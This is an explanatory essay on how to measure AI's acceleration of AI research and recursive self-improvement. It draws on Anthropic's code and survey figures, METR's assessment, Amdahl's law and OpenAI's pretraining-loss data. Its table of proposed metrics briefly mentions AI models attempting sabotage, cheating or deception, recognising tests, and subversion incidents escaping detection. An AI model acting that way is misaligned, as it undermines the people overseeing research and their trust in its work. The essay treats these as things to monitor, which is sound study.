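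Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it broadly, to include any AI help with AI research, but warns that full autonomy is the case most likely to be explosive.

Work that AI leads under human supervision falls between these. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt. OpenAI has announced a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

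An AI's autonomy is a poor measure of how much it accelerates research. An AI that needed no human help but only ever trained a copy of itself would arguably meet the narrow definition without speeding anything up. The definition would also exclude a laboratory where people led every project but AI doubled their pace. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

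### Levels and taxonomies

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in China, grades AI systems on a five-level scale. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide what to do about them, and eventually they also improve how they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, notes that this describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

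A system can rank fairly high on a scale of self-improvement without producing a better model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) uses a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues, which runs from executing improvements to improving the improvement process. The paper describes a system that improves a set of skills for robots and other embodied agents, and claims the first three levels for it but not the fifth. The paper also counts a gain as self-improvement only when a control group of versions provides a baseline, which is a stricter standard of evidence than a level alone.

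In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy of activities relevant to RSI, whereas the five levels classify whole systems. Classifying activities seems better for a laboratory, because AI can be advanced at one part of the work and play no role in another. According to Sarma and colleagues, several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

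### The laboratories' thresholds

Companies' safety frameworks need thresholds that people can apply before the loop is complete. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the frameworks as they stood in March 2026. Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

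A laboratory could pass only one of the two thresholds, because Anthropic's concerns results and OpenAI's concerns help. Suppose each assistant does the work of one extra researcher, which doubles the workforce. If the parallel-work exponent $\lambda$ in the Jones equation is 0.6, progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. That would meet OpenAI's threshold, but the speed of progress would fall well short of doubling.

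Both thresholds sensibly use a dated baseline, so the comparison doesn't shift as staff get used to better tools. But applying Anthropic's threshold means deciding what counts as two years of progress, which raises the same problems as capability scales, and for OpenAI's someone must judge how much a hypothetical assistant would have helped.

### What Anthropic's figures count

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If anything, this figure is too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

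The share of lines written by AI gives a line in a routine test the same weight as the one line that makes a training run work. It also doesn't show who decided the code should exist. In a separate analysis of sessions with its coding tool, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to produce, people ask for more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before. Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

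The 26 per cent figure covers larger units of work. It is the share of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude leads. This is consistent with the 80 per cent figure, since Claude can write nearly all the code for a project that a person leads. But Claude may not have chosen the tasks it leads, and those tasks do not necessarily finish sooner.

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams about their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects is useful because it excludes work that AI made worth doing for the first time. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

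There are good reasons to discount such answers further. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own survey (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. By October, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model were claiming to be about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

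Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement, which still comes mostly from people. It collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

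This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

### Why automation is not speed-up

Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days of work, one step after another. Writing code and running experiments take 80 days, and choosing what to try and checking the results take 20. Even if AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the model would still take 20 days, so development can become at most five times as fast unless the choosing and checking also speed up.

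In general, if AI does a share $a$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people did, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula uses a share of time, so Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent of merged lines can't be used in it directly. If people used to spend 30 of the 100 days typing code, automating 80 per cent of that saves 24 days. Development then takes 76 days, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

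The remaining work can also grow. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much code. If the extra code in the first example adds 20 days of review, development takes 40 days and the speedup falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold.

Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people would spend their time on the small fraction of work that involves setting directions. But as long as people do a fixed fraction of the work, the speed-up has a limit, as with any partial automation. The acceleration compounds only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work or makes that work more effective.

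AI might do the latter. The formula assumes that the 20 days of human work stay the same, but with better experiments, people might need fewer rounds of choosing and checking. Computing power limits the speedup, because experiments take time on a fixed stock of chips no matter who designs them. Estimates differ on how far extra researchers can replace experiments.

The table also shows why automation shares could give little warning of faster progress. An increase of only four percentage points, from 95 to 99 per cent, raises the maximum speed-up from 20 to 100. Chan and colleagues make the same point about a laboratory that has automated everything except one human activity, such as setting the research direction. Its automation figures would already be high, even though progress had hardly accelerated. Automating the last activity could then speed up progress dramatically with little change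 in those figures.

### The missing counterfactual

Measuring what AI adds requires knowing what would have happened without it. For small tasks, experimenters can randomly decide whether a developer may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 per cent longer. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18 per cent for developers who had also taken part in the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

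METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the later experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, since the people who rely most on AI have the most to lose by agreeing to work without it.

AI and human researchers can also be compared by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement, with AI cheaper below it and people cheaper above. METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about \$2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between \$0 and \$3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and newer models may do much better.

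Nobody can run a whole laboratory twice, once with AI and once without. The usual substitute is the laboratory's own past.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

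A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration came around the time developers began training models to reason at length, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and spent more computing power on each answer. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of that acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

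That makes AI's own effect smaller than the headline figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This is a large effect for a whole company, but far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported for themselves.

The baseline is also uncertain. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than benchmarks, citing data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations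 of METR's time horizons predicted.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thinks Anthropic has passed its own threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the answer depends on the comparison period. METR compared Anthropic's pace with 2024 and 2025, while the threshold refers to 2018 to 2024.

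Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, because the pace might double once and then hold steady. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

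### OpenAI's pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the average over many tokens is the log-perplexity. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, disclosed this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that the test used a fixed snapshot of the code, which OpenAI kept out of training.

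GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct next token. The loss was about 0.91 (40 per cent) for GPT-4 and about 0.76 (47 per cent) for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

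OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, although the acceleration looks like what an improvement loop would produce. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI has reasons both to overstate its models' abilities and to understate a loop that worries regulators, so its explanation isn't decisive, but nobody outside the company has better evidence.

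Much of the sevenfold ratio comes from how slowly the loss fell before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but through post-training and longer reasoning, which the measure doesn't capture. If the loss had fallen twice as fast in those years, the same curve for 2026 would give a ratio of 3.5. A company that returned to pretraining after a long break could produce a sharp bend in the curve without any help from AI.

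The measurement may also be wrong. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. The choice of test matters too, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. OpenAI calls code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason.

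On the other hand, the ratio could understate the change. Some of the code is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor. Since nobody knows where the floor is, a loss that falls seven times as fast can't be converted into a rate of growth in capability.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

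Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure can track automation and propose using 14 together. Some cover oversight, because people also have more to check when the loop runs faster.

| Metric | What it would track | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do the work | Tests lack the vague goals and long projects of real research |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Who does best on the same tasks | Expensive, and depends on the people and tasks |
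| Oversight red-teaming | How much deliberate sabotage the company's checks catch | Doesn't show whether AI would attempt it unprompted |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models may recognise the test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported use and productivity | Subjective |
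| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching training runs | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Hours are not output |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's work and how long they go unnoticed | People disagree on what a defect is |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Some may escape detection |
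| Headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the work | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to AI working inside the company | Market demand also shifts it |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The easiest metrics to collect are often the hardest to interpret. Suppose a laboratory spends \$100 million on research staff and \$300 million on computing, so that capital makes up 75 per cent of the total. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, capital's share rises to 86 per cent, even though AI has taken over none of the researchers' work.

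Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams are the only metric on the list that includes a counterfactual. If a laboratory repeated them with each new model, on tasks from its own research, it could see whether each generation did research better than the last. Chan and colleagues caution that human participants vary, which makes results hard to compare over time. Compute efficiency measures progress more directly, but it improves for many reasons besides automation.

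None of the 14 records the generation time, although the possibility of singular growth depends on it. Laboratories could easily add it, since they know when each training run began and ended and when staff started using the result.

### What the laboratories don't report

Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much of the research is automated with AI, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last measure would be the most useful for judging the loop but the hardest to produce, because an idea can pass through several people and models before anyone tests it.

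Outside access helps only to a limited extent. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His fear is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it.

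Companies' own accounts can't fill the gap. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Chan and colleagues had warned that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and recommended that outside organisations collect some of the data using standard methods.

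Better measurements would not settle how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't specify how much automation is too much. It also notes that Anthropic has reported several measures of its own but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits, and that none of those measures covers whether staff still understand the research AI does for them.
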